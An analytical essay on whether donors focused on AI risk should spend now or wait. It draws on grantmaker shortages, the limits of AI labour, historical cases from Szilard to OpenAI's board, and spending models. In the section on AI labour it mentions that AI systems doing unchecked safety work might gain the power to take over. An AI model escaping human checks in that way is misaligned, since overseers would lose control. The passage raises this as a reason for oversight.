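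Quasi-option value, the value of keeping options open until more information arrives, normally favours delay. A treaty between rival countries is an exception, because learning which country is ahead destroys the opportunity to agree on one. A donor can't sign a treaty on behalf of the United States, but she can pay researchers to work out how each country could check that the other is complying. That work could take years, and it will be worth much less once one country is clearly ahead.

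### Serial depth

Some projects take years however much money a donor has. Their serial depth, the number of steps that people must complete one after another, sets a minimum time. For example, negotiators must draft a treaty before their allies can debate it and then ratify it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even superintelligence might not dramatically speed up negotiations over new treaties and institutions. They add that people in power usually serve for years and may take months or years to replace. Anyone who wants responsible leaders in charge when superintelligence arrives has to act before those leaders take office.

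Building a new organisation takes many steps that have to happen in sequence. Carol N writes that new organisations need time to work out what to do, to find something that people want from them, and to build trust inside the organisation and legitimacy outside it. A group that advises ministers, for example, has to give some good advice and then wait for events to show that it was good before anyone relies on the group.

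Suppose an organisation can make good use of $1 million in its first year, and twice as much in each year after that. If a donor founds it six years before the deadline, it can use $63 million in that time. If she founds it a year later, it can use only $31 million, and if she waits until two years are left, it can use only $3 million, even if she has $100 million to give.

A patient donor can reply that much of this is ordinary diminishing returns. If an organisation can use only $1 million this year, a second million does little good, and any sensible plan will spread the money over several years. Trammell includes diminishing returns in his model of patient giving, and in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues he cites them as a reason to split money between current work and a fund for later work. On this view, serial depth is one more reason returns diminish quickly, and it needs no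 special treatment.

The reply is partly right. A second organisation that could use $10.5 million in any year, whatever happened before, could also use $63 million over six years. A donor who arrived with two years left could still give it $21 million, but could give the growing organisation only $3 million. The $18 million difference arises because each year's growth depends on the work of earlier years, which a model with only diminishing returns within each year would not capture.

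But the example also supports waiting with most of the money. The growing organisation uses $15 million in its first four years and $48 million in the last two, so a patient donor can hold about three-quarters of the money for four years without losing anything, provided she gives the other quarter on time.

Trammell made an exception for people who expect transformative AI within about ten years, agreeing that they have a very important and fleeting opportunity to spend. If transformative AI is further away, he thought it was again unclear whether to spend now or wait.

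### The shortage of grantmakers

Funders need time to grow as well. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving extended the application deadline for jobs on its AI grantmaking teams because too few people had applied. It expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year with money from its main funding partner, and it was also advising dozens of other donors. It estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and quite possibly more than $100 million. It often hired fewer people than it had planned to, and the money that the additional hires would have handled usually sat in an account for another year.

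The shortage may not be so severe. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, brings in temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. One of them named five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million, and couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund them.

Coefficient Giving argued that some of these organisations want money from other funders to avoid depending on one, and that others are waiting for someone to review them. Some could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. It was also shifting from waiting for applications to identifying missing projects and recruiting people to found them, which takes far more staff time per dollar, and it had closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. Recent graduates have done well as grantmakers, and several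 directed large sums within eighteen months, but the teams can take on only a limited number of them before they need more experienced managers.

Unfilled jobs are fairly good evidence of a shortage, even though employers have an obvious interest in telling potential applicants how badly they are needed. The disagreement suggests that donors can give more to established organisations quite quickly, but that few people can see what is missing and find someone to build it. A donor who arrives late with a lot of money may therefore be able to expand what already exists but not create much that is new.

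The shortage could get much worse. Berger guessed that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might together give away $40 billion a year. If each grantmaker handles between $30 million and $100 million a year, that would take roughly 400 to 1,300 grantmakers. Suppose there are 50 suitable people today and each can train one more every year. It would take three years to reach 400 and nearly five to reach 1,300.

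Donors could manage with fewer people by making bigger grants. Carol N doubts that going quickly from small grants to huge ones works very well, and mentions the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic case. But she offers no evidence that Scott's gifts turned out badly, and a large gift to a competent organisation may be better than a perfect grant that arrives two years late.

### Whether AI labour removes these limits

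In their conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson answer most of this by saying they expect donors to buy AI labour instead of hiring people. A donor in year ten might set up an organisation with a thousand AI workers in an afternoon, and a few hundred of them could be grantmakers.

How much time this saves depends on the part of a project that AI can't speed up. Suppose a project takes six years, of which four consist of research, drafting and analysis and two consist of waiting for other people to decide or respond. If AI does its part *k* times as fast, the project takes

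2 + 4/*k* years.

Suppose a project needs four years of labour and two years of waiting that AI can't shorten. With AI that works ten times as fast, the project takes 2.4 years, and with AI that works a hundred times as fast it still takes slightly more than two. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. A donor who expects AI labour to make up for a late start has to ask how long the waiting is.

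MacAskill worries that donors can learn to give on a large scale only one step at a time. If he is right, the waiting may be long. Suppose that a grant takes eighteen months to show results, and that a foundation needs three rounds of grants to learn how to work in a new field. Learning would then take four and a half years, even if AI systems could analyse each round in a minute. The foundation could learn more from each round by making a hundred grants at once, but it would still have to wait eighteen months before it could use the first round's results to design the second.

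But the results may also come faster. If AI systems do the grantee's research, a project that used to take eighteen months might take a week, and the foundation could finish its three rounds in a month. This is most plausible for work that people do entirely by thinking or writing software, such as the research in population ethics that MacAskill and Davidson want to fund. It is least plausible where the result depends on a court, a legislature, the trust of officials or the date of an election, which better analysis won't bring forward.

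People also have to check what the AI systems produce. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who in 2024 led technical AI safety grantmaking at what is now Coefficient Giving, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. Checking everything the AI does slows people down, but leaving some of it unchecked may give AI systems the power to take over.

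A foundation would face a milder version of the same choice. If its AI systems recommend a thousand grants and one person can properly check five a day, checking them all takes 200 working days. Other AI systems could do the checking, but the trustees would then need a reason to trust those systems. The most convincing reason would be a record of grants that turned out well, which would take years to build.

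Cotra also describes a wider dispute about bottlenecks, in which estimates of how much AI will speed up economic growth differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Those who expect little change think that optimists always overlook bottlenecks. Those who expect explosive growth examine each proposed bottleneck and conclude that it might keep growth below 1,000 per cent a year, but is no reason to expect growth to stay near 2 per cent.

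A donor doesn't have to settle this, because the whole economy could be growing very fast while the committee she needs to persuade still meets once a quarter. Fast growth would make the committee's slowness do more harm, since much more would change between meetings. She needs to know which of her own projects will have to wait for people, and she can find out now by asking her grantees where their time goes.

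She can also start building the record her trustees will want. For the next few years she could have AI systems recommend grants alongside her staff, fund some of each, and compare the results. If she plans to hand most of her giving over to AI systems in year ten, and grants take eighteen months to show results, a first comparison started in year nine would not produce results in time.

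## What early action on past technologies achieved

People have tried to prepare for dangerous technologies before, so a donor can compare the arguments for spending now or waiting with how those attempts turned out. She would want to know what people could foresee at the time, what they did, what it achieved, and whether waiting would have been better.

Katja Grace asked similar questions in two 2015 case studies, one on the physicist Leo Szilard and nuclear weapons and the other on the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing. She wrote them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) lists the features that made AI safety look unpromising to Alexander Berger, then at GiveWell. The problem was new and complicated, few eminent scientists worried about it, and people were acting fifteen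 or more years ahead. Their solutions would be useful for little else, and they would get little feedback on whether they were helping. Grace wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded under such conditions.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

Szilard fled Germany in 1933 and thought of a nuclear chain reaction while living in London. If one neutron could make an atom release two, each of those could set off another atom, and the energy released would grow rapidly. He patented the idea in 1934. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, after Szilard told it the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

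At that point nobody had discovered fission, and Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he described. In Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, Alex Wellerstein concludes that the patent doesn't describe a bomb, or really a reactor. Much of it concerns carbon and beryllium atoms passing single and double neutrons back and forth, which would not have worked. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the idea in 1934, and Szilard eventually gave up on it himself. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalls that in December 1938, after some disappointing experiments with indium, he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent, a month before he heard that German chemists had split uranium.

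Five years of early work had produced almost nothing that anyone could use, but they had prepared Szilard for the discovery of fission. Wellerstein says in Grace (2014), *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that nobody was readier to see what fission meant, because Szilard could quickly tell which of his old ideas had been good. It may also be lucky that the early work failed. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, since Germany might then have built the bomb first.

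In 1939 Leo Szilard had only weeks to persuade physicists to keep their fission results secret. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of physicists in Paris, that the Americans might soon ask him to withhold results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes what followed. The French heard nothing more and reported in print that fission releases neutrons. By early April, leading physicists in Britain and the United States had agreed to withhold further papers, and Niels Bohr was willing to ask the same of his institute in Denmark. But Joliot refused, and later that month his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. That paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments,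 which began supporting research.

More money would not have persuaded Joliot. His group thought the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and a mistaken news report had led them to believe Americans had already published the important result. Weart suggests they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Szilard had seen the danger before anyone else, but he lacked the standing to make others act on it.

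Szilard kept trying to keep fission research secret, and in 1940 he had more success. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. When Szilard asked him not to publish this, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually told him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. That June, Gregory Breit, who had talked at length with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner about secrecy, began asking journals to send him papers on fission before publishing them. Within weeks, his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject.

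It is uncertain how much this achieved. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's other case study, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. His best-known act, the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, may have mattered even less. Physics World says the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, but Wellerstein thinks the project would have happened at about the same time without it, because it was a 1941 British report that changed American minds. He considers the secrecy campaign more important, since it created a paper-review system that the government later took over.

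If Szilard had waited for the discovery of fission before doing anything, the world would have lost little except his own preparation. Once fission was known, waiting would have been a mistake. Szilard had complained in 1935 that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Someone who first raised secrecy in June 1940 would probably have found the carbon measurement already in print.

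Later still, scientists understood the bomb much better but could do much less about it, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* describes how Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill to plan for after the war, and how the two leaders agreed to put him under surveillance. In May 1945 Szilard went to Washington and tried unsuccessfully to convince Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, that the United States should not drop it on Japanese cities.

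### The pause on gene splicing

The biologists who met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 were dealing with a danger that was already in their laboratories. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg meant to put the result into living bacteria, but he put the experiment on hold after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that it might cause cancer in people. In 1973 a new method made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, which they all did. The conference ended the pause and drew up safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, made a condition of its grants.

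This action was prompt, but it was not early in the sense that matters to a patient donor, because Grace found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. A few people had worried slightly sooner. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty scientists talked informally until midnight about the possible hazards of genetic engineering.

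The danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reports no documented hazard to public health from hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that the fears were greatly overstated, yet call the conference a remarkable success. The two judgments are compatible. Many of the scientists who wanted to be careful never thought a disaster was likely, but the escape of an engineered disease could not have been undone, and the pause stopped work on some experiments for only about seven months.

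The conference also brought benefits that did not depend on the danger being real. Scientists with no training in handling microbes had been rushing into the field, and the guidelines forced them to learn basic laboratory safety. The public came to trust the scientists more, and Congress never passed a law restricting their work, though this may not have benefited anyone else. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in.

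It is much less clear that the precautions would have prevented a real catastrophe. Scientists bred weakened bacteria that they thought could not survive outside the laboratory, but the bacteria were hardier than expected. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would only delay it by about a month.

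Waiting a few years would probably have made the 1975 conference harder to hold. Berg thinks it succeeded partly because scientists settled the matter before an entrenched opposition had formed. The organisers chose to wait on biological weapons, gene therapy and genetically modified crops, expecting people to deal with those when they became imminent. By 2004 Berg thought that a similar meeting on crops or stem cells would fail, because commercial interests and religious objections had made compromise difficult. An earlier meeting on stem cells might not have done better, since people would probably have disagreed about the ethics of embryo research in 1975 too.

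Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that scientists and companies are more likely to restrain themselves when the field is small, the risk is easy to see and governments might step in. Support from journals and well-credentialed scientists also helps. Biologists had nearly all of these advantages in 1975. AI researchers have never had them all at once, because the field was already enormous by the time many prominent researchers were worried.

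### Safety rules for nanotechnology

Asilomar inspired a group who wanted safety rules ready before they were needed. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. In February 1999 twelve people, including Drexler, spent a weekend in Monterey drafting rules for such machines. The Foresight Institute published the rules in June 2000 and announced them in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

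Under the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines, no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Any machine that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that a single copying error makes the whole blueprint meaningless. The institute cited the NIH rules on gene splicing as proof that people can prepare in advance. But those rules covered experiments that biologists could already do, while nobody knew how to build a replicator.

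The guidelines began to go out of date before the technology they covered existed. By 2004 the Foresight Institute favoured small machines fixed inside a factory, which would be harmless if removed. Many of the rules about free-living replicators therefore had little to do with what the technology's supporters wanted to build. The technology did not arrive either. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found no scientific consensus on whether it was possible or when it might arrive, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) still placed it in its early stages.

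Nearly all of this work could have waited. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis 2009) proposed exploring something like Asilomar for nanotechnology once self-replicating machines were imminent, which seems right. Fortunately, the mistake took only one workshop and some years of occasional editing. A donor who had put $100 million into the same rules would have lost nearly all of it.

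She could have paid someone to watch the field instead. A commenter on a forum post about the Open Philanthropy review, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2020), recalls the argument that anyone following the technology would probably notice a sudden jump in its capabilities. That person could also track investment. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says the problem is less urgent because relatively little money goes into developing the technology. By that measure, AI already looked quite different in 2014, because Google had just bought the AI company DeepMind.

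### Which early AI research found a use

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, probably the most widely used piece of early safety research. They wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the system then trains to get high scores. If the two clips score *A* and *B*, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

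e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*).

An option that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Researchers used about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The method predated chatbots like today's and did not depend on anyone foreseeing them. It needed only a system that could learn and a person who could tell good behaviour from bad. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions, and it was part of ChatGPT's training.

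Even without this apparent success of early research, a company would probably have found a similar method within a few years, because companies needed some way to make their models obey users. This is one of the ways Ord thought early work could be wasted. The method also made language models much easier to sell, which drew more money into AI. It reduced the number of rude answers, but how much it reduced the risk of catastrophe is still in dispute.

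In the same years MIRI studied idealised reasoners, hoping to learn how to make a very powerful AI safe before anyone built one. Its best-known technical result, *Logical Induction* (2016), describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The procedure is far too slow for anything but toy problems, and AI companies do not use it to train or test their models. MIRI said in 2020 that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and it later moved most of its effort to policy and public communication.

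Many of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) criticised MIRI, though nobody from MIRI was available to reply and the sample was not representative. MIRI could fairly say that its theory was meant for systems more capable than today's. It also contributed more to the field than its theorems. Christiano wrote a logic paper with MIRI researchers in 2013, four years before the paper on human preferences. He might have worked on AI safety anyway, but donors who supported MIRI for its mathematics may have achieved more through the people it brought together.

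The two kinds of research differed most in how quickly researchers could find out they were wrong. Christiano's team could see within hours whether the robot had learned to do a backflip, while MIRI's researchers had no system to test their ideas on. A donor in 2015 could have noticed this difference without predicting which kind of AI would succeed.

Even a well-placed observer could misjudge early work. In 2012 and 2013, MacAskill attended seminars for *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book arguing that very capable AI could be catastrophic. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says he found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky" and did not expect them to have much effect. He now says he was wrong, because the ideas became enormously influential and most people who use them don't know where they came from.

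His admission is good evidence that early thinking can matter more than it seems at the time. It is consistent with Ord's advice to wait, which did not cover work that helps people decide what to worry about. But early work can be influential without being beneficial. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both recommended Bostrom's book before they helped found OpenAI in 2015, so the book may have sped up the race Bostrom warned about.

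### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with this larger proposal. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money would fund.

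The opportunity did not last. The $30 million was about 3 per cent of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. If Open Philanthropy had kept its $30 million and somehow multiplied it tenfold by 2023, it would have had $300 million. By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

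Few other funders could have made the same deal. Two OpenAI researchers were already technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which disclosed that they also had close personal ties to Karnofsky. Those relationships gave it access to OpenAI, but outsiders had reason to doubt that it had judged the grant impartially.

People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. The writer Ben Hoffman objected within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that OpenAI must have been getting something else in return for the seat because the grant was so small, and he thought this was the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. Later critics added that the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about AI, and that OpenAI then set off a commercial race. Defenders can answer that OpenAI would have grown without the grant, and that it was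 better to have someone on the board who took the danger seriously.

Neither side can prove its case, because the board's discussions were mostly private. The best public test came in November 2023, after Karnofsky had left. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board in 2021, was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had kept its legal powers but could no longer use them against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft.

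The grant therefore clearly illustrates an opportunity that a donor would have missed by waiting, but it is a weak example of early funding that worked. If influence over a young company lasts only until large investors arrive, a donor who buys it has to know what she wants to change in those first few years. Open Philanthropy might have got more for its money by asking for binding commitments in 2017, when OpenAI still needed donors, though OpenAI might have refused.

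### How Ord's advice turned out

In 2014 Ord suggested spending roughly the next decade on building capacity and setting direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until after that. The survey he used gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among the most cited researchers. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is not much earlier, but the range of dates matters more to the plan than the median. A plan that begins most research in 2024 leaves twenty-one years for it if the technology arrives in 2045, but six if it arrives in 2030.

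For research, the advice to wait looks mostly right. By 2024 researchers had language models to experiment on, and much of the work done since 2014 was no longer relevant. The paper on human preferences is an exception.

The advice to build capacity is harder to judge because people only partly followed it. The shortage of grantmakers in 2026 suggests that the field should have trained more of them earlier. But building capacity also went badly wrong at least once. Ord had warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or become more likely to collapse. In 2022 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a fund that within a few months committed about $160 million to projects, many of them in effective altruism. FTX went bankrupt that November amid a fraud, and many groups that had counted on the fund's money had to cut back or close.

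In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum reposted Ord's essay with a poll asking whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One commenter thought so, because the community still had too little talent and power for the problems it wanted to solve. He was not very confident, since this meant questioning "a pretty marked success" in research. Another said her answer mostly reflected her view that people who expect AI very soon have too much influence on the discussion. These are the opinions of forum users who chose to respond, and they can't establish whether Ord was right.

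### How far a few cases can be trusted

AI Impacts looked for past efforts that resembled AI safety, so these cases are not a random sample. It listed four, all about nuclear weapons. Three were Szilard's, and the fourth was a novel H. G. Wells published in 1914. Szilard later said the novel had influenced him, so the four cases are not independent.

The record probably makes early action look more successful than it was. If ten of a hundred early efforts succeed, and historians write about nine of the successes but only nine of the ninety failures, a reader will conclude that half of all such efforts work. The twelve people in Monterey are unusual because they failed publicly and kept the documents online.

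Missed opportunities bias the record the other way, because people who never acted seldom leave anything to study. One exception is a missed chance to discover fission earlier. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that Fermi might have broken uranium into large pieces without realising it. She was right, but almost nobody took her seriously. We know of her suggestion because she published it, and other physicists may have had the same idea without telling anyone. Even in this case it is hard to say what the world lost, because a donor who paid Noddack to test her idea could have given Hitler's Germany a four-year head start.

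The cases can still be used to refute sweeping claims. Szilard's success with the carbon measurement shows that early action sometimes has an effect, and the nanotechnology guidelines show that it isn't always worth the trouble. But a donor can't use these cases to estimate how often early grants succeed. Funders could help answer that question by publishing the proposals they reject, with their reasons, so that in ten years someone could check which projects went ahead anyway and what became of them.

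## Calculating when to spend

A donor can't learn from a handful of famous cases how often early grants succeed, but she can work out what she would have to believe for waiting to be the better choice. Waiting is better if *G* × *v*ₜ > *v*₀, where *G* is the factor by which her money grows, *v*ₜ is the good a dollar does later, and *v*₀ is the good a dollar does now. *G* and *v*ₜ each combine separate judgements, which are easier to check one at a time.

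### A rule with four numbers

Suppose the donor is choosing between spending a dollar now and spending it in twelve years. She needs to estimate

- *g*, how many times as much work the money will buy by then, after allowing for rising costs;
- *a*, how many times as much good the same work will do because she can aim it better;
- *s*, the chance that the money survives and still serves its purpose;
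- *v*, the share of the later value that lies in opportunities she recognises and can still use.

Waiting is better if

*g* × *a* × *s* × *v* > 1.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to data. Suppose *g* is 2, which requires a return of about 6 per cent a year above the rise in costs. Let *a* be 3, the gain to a donor who faces three equally likely problems and learns for certain which one is real. Let *s* be 0.8, which allows for losing just under 2 per cent a year. These multiply to 4.8, so the donor should wait if *v*, the share of the later value still within reach, is above about 0.21. If *v* is 0.5, a held dollar does 2.4 times as much good as a dollar spent now. If *v* is 0.2, it does 0.96 times as much, and she should spend now.

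With these numbers, she could expect to miss more than three-quarters of the later value and still be right to wait. But an *a* of 3 is optimistic for a donor in 2026. If she can pick the right problem 60 per cent of the time now, and waiting would raise that to 80 per cent, her *a* is only 1.33 and the break-even *v* rises to 0.47. If her money also grew tenfold instead of doubling, the break-even would fall to 0.09. So two donors who agree about how many opportunities will disappear can still disagree about waiting, because one expects higher returns from AI shares.

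### How much to spend now

Under the rule, the donor spends everything or nothing, because the rule assumes that her last dollar does as much good as her first. She would hold all $100 million at a *v* of 0.22 and spend it all at 0.20, but nobody can estimate *v* that precisely.

Suppose instead that the good she does at each date grows with the square root of what she spends. If she spends a share *x* of her fund now, the good she can expect is proportional to

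√*x* + *m* × √(1 − *x*), where *m* = *a* × *s* × *v* × √*g*.

The growth factor *g* is under a square root because it only gives her more money to spend, and extra money has diminishing returns. The other three change how much good a given sum does. She does best when moving one more dollar from later to now would change nothing, which happens when

*x* = 1 / (1 + *m*²).

With the same inputs as before, she should spend about 26 per cent now if *v* is 0.5 and about 68 per cent if *v* is 0.2. She always spends some money at each date, because the first dollar spent at either date goes to the best project available then and does far more good than the last dollar spent at the other.

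The faster returns diminish, the further the answer moves from all-or-nothing. In the table, an exponent of 0.5 means that returns grow with the square root of spending, and a lower exponent means extra money adds less.

| Good grows with spending to the power of | Share to spend now if *v* = 0.5 | Share to spend now if *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 71% |
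| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 0% | 100% |

A donor who can't decide whether *v* is 0.5 or 0.2 could spend half now. With square-root returns, an even split does 97 per cent as much good as the best split if *v* is 0.5, and 98 per cent if it is 0.2. If she spends everything at the wrong time, she does only a little over half as much good as she could have. Avoiding the extremes therefore matters much more than finding the exact share.

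The formula also helps show how far apart the two sides of the 2026 dispute are. Carol N reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5 per cent of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N's side thinks the figure should be closer to 30 to 50 per cent. Neither side used this formula, but with square-root returns, 5 per cent implies an *m* of about 4.4, and 30 to 50 per cent implies an *m* between 1 and 1.5.

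Suppose both sides expect money to grow tenfold, the low end of the range MacAskill and Davidson gave in their conversation for Forethought. MacAskill's figure then requires *a* × *s* × *v* to be about 1.4, which means better aim more than makes up for everything the donor loses by waiting. Carol N's figures require it to be between 0.3 and 0.5. The two sides could therefore agree about share prices and still disagree by a factor of three or four about how much good a later dollar does.

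### Why the four numbers move together

The donor can't estimate the four numbers separately and multiply their averages, because *a* and *v* both depend on how quickly AI advances. The faster it advances, the more she will learn in twelve years, but the fewer opportunities will be left. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with *a* at 4 and *v* at 0.1 if progress is fast, and *a* at 2 and *v* at 0.9 if it is slow. The averages are 3 and 0.5, and multiplying them to get 1.5 led to the answer of 2.4 above. But the average of *a* × *v* is 1.1, so the correct answer is 1.76. With square-root returns, the share to spend now rises from 26 to 39 per cent.

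Growth is linked to the other numbers too, as the example of a boom in AI shares showed. A donor who buys riskier investments to raise *g* also lowers *s*. All four numbers depend on how long she waits. Holding money for two years might give her most of the gain in aim while nearly every opportunity is still open, so she should run the calculation for several dates before concluding that waiting is a bad idea.

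She can also change the numbers by spending. When *v* is 0.2, holding the whole fund is slightly worse than spending it all today. Suppose that spending a tenth of it now, on people who will notice opportunities and be able to use them, would raise *v* to 0.3. Even if those people achieved nothing else, holding the other nine-tenths would then do about 1.3 times as much good as spending the whole fund today.

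### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer calculated a whole spending schedule, including the years between dates that a two-date rule mostly leaves out. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money meant for making AGI go well and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much on influence and how much to keep invested.

Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is control over how companies develop AGI, and the funder can get it through personal connections or through laws. With Cook's standard inputs, the two stocks change each year according to

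change in research = *x*ᴿ^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = *c* × *x*ᴵ^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence,

where *x*ᴿ and *x*ᴵ are what the funder spends on each, in millions of dollars a year. Doubling the research budget therefore produces only 23 per cent more new research, and doubling the influence budget adds even less. Old research keeps half its value for about 23 years, but influence loses half its value in under three, because the companies that the funder knows may fall behind or face new competitors. Having influence makes it easier to get more, since people trust those whom others already trust.

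The factor *c* is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 for 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02 as more groups competed to influence AI. At 0.02, a donor would have to spend thirty times as much as in 2022 to buy the same influence.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives in a given year, is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time. A little preparation hardly helps, a moderate amount helps a lot, and beyond that more adds little. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

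∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it does, and *d* is a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, mostly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

Cook and Corlouer tried three sets of AGI arrival dates, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 per cent in the easy case, 10 per cent in the medium case and 4 per cent in the hard one. The table shows the average share of capital the funder should spend each year until 2030. The figure in brackets is the whole schedule's gain over spending 4 per cent of capital every year, split evenly between research and influence.

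| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 38%) | 18% (gain 18%) | 15% (gain 12%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 10% (gain 12%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12%) | 8% (gain 6%) | 5% (gain 2%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and the figures Cook and Corlouer give for the hard cases vary by a few percentage points within their text. They estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3 per cent a year in 2022, and concluded that this was too low. The best schedule was usually 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only what the investments earned.

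In the standard case, the best schedule gives a discounted chance of success of about 0.32, so a 15 per cent gain adds only about four percentage points. That is still a large improvement if the alternative is an existential catastrophe. But starting with half as much money would cut the discounted chance of success by 31 per cent, so a funder may lose less by spending at the wrong rate than by investing badly.

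### What drives the spending rate

AGI's arrival date has the largest effect on the spending rate in most cases. If AGI is easy or moderately difficult to get right, moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2040 lowers the yearly spending rate by 7 to 18 percentage points.

A harder problem means spending faster if the date is close but more slowly if it is far away, because money helps most on the steep part of the S-shaped curve. When the date is close, the funder has to rush to reach that part, but with more time she saves until she can afford to reach it. For the same reason, a funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it each year.

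A lower growth rate reduces the share that the funder should spend each year. This seems odd, because slower growth makes holding money less attractive. It is probably because a funder who expects to be much richer in 2030 can count on being well prepared for a late arrival, so she can use more of today's money to prepare for an early one. This assumes that money in the movement would grow at 20 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 per cent.

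Cook and Corlouer mostly advised funders who expect AGI soon against saving in case it arrives late. For funders who expect it late, spending fast in case it arrives early is sometimes worthwhile, when research can't replace influence and influence is quickly losing its value or becoming more expensive. They pointed out that funders can make this second bet only while an early arrival is still possible.

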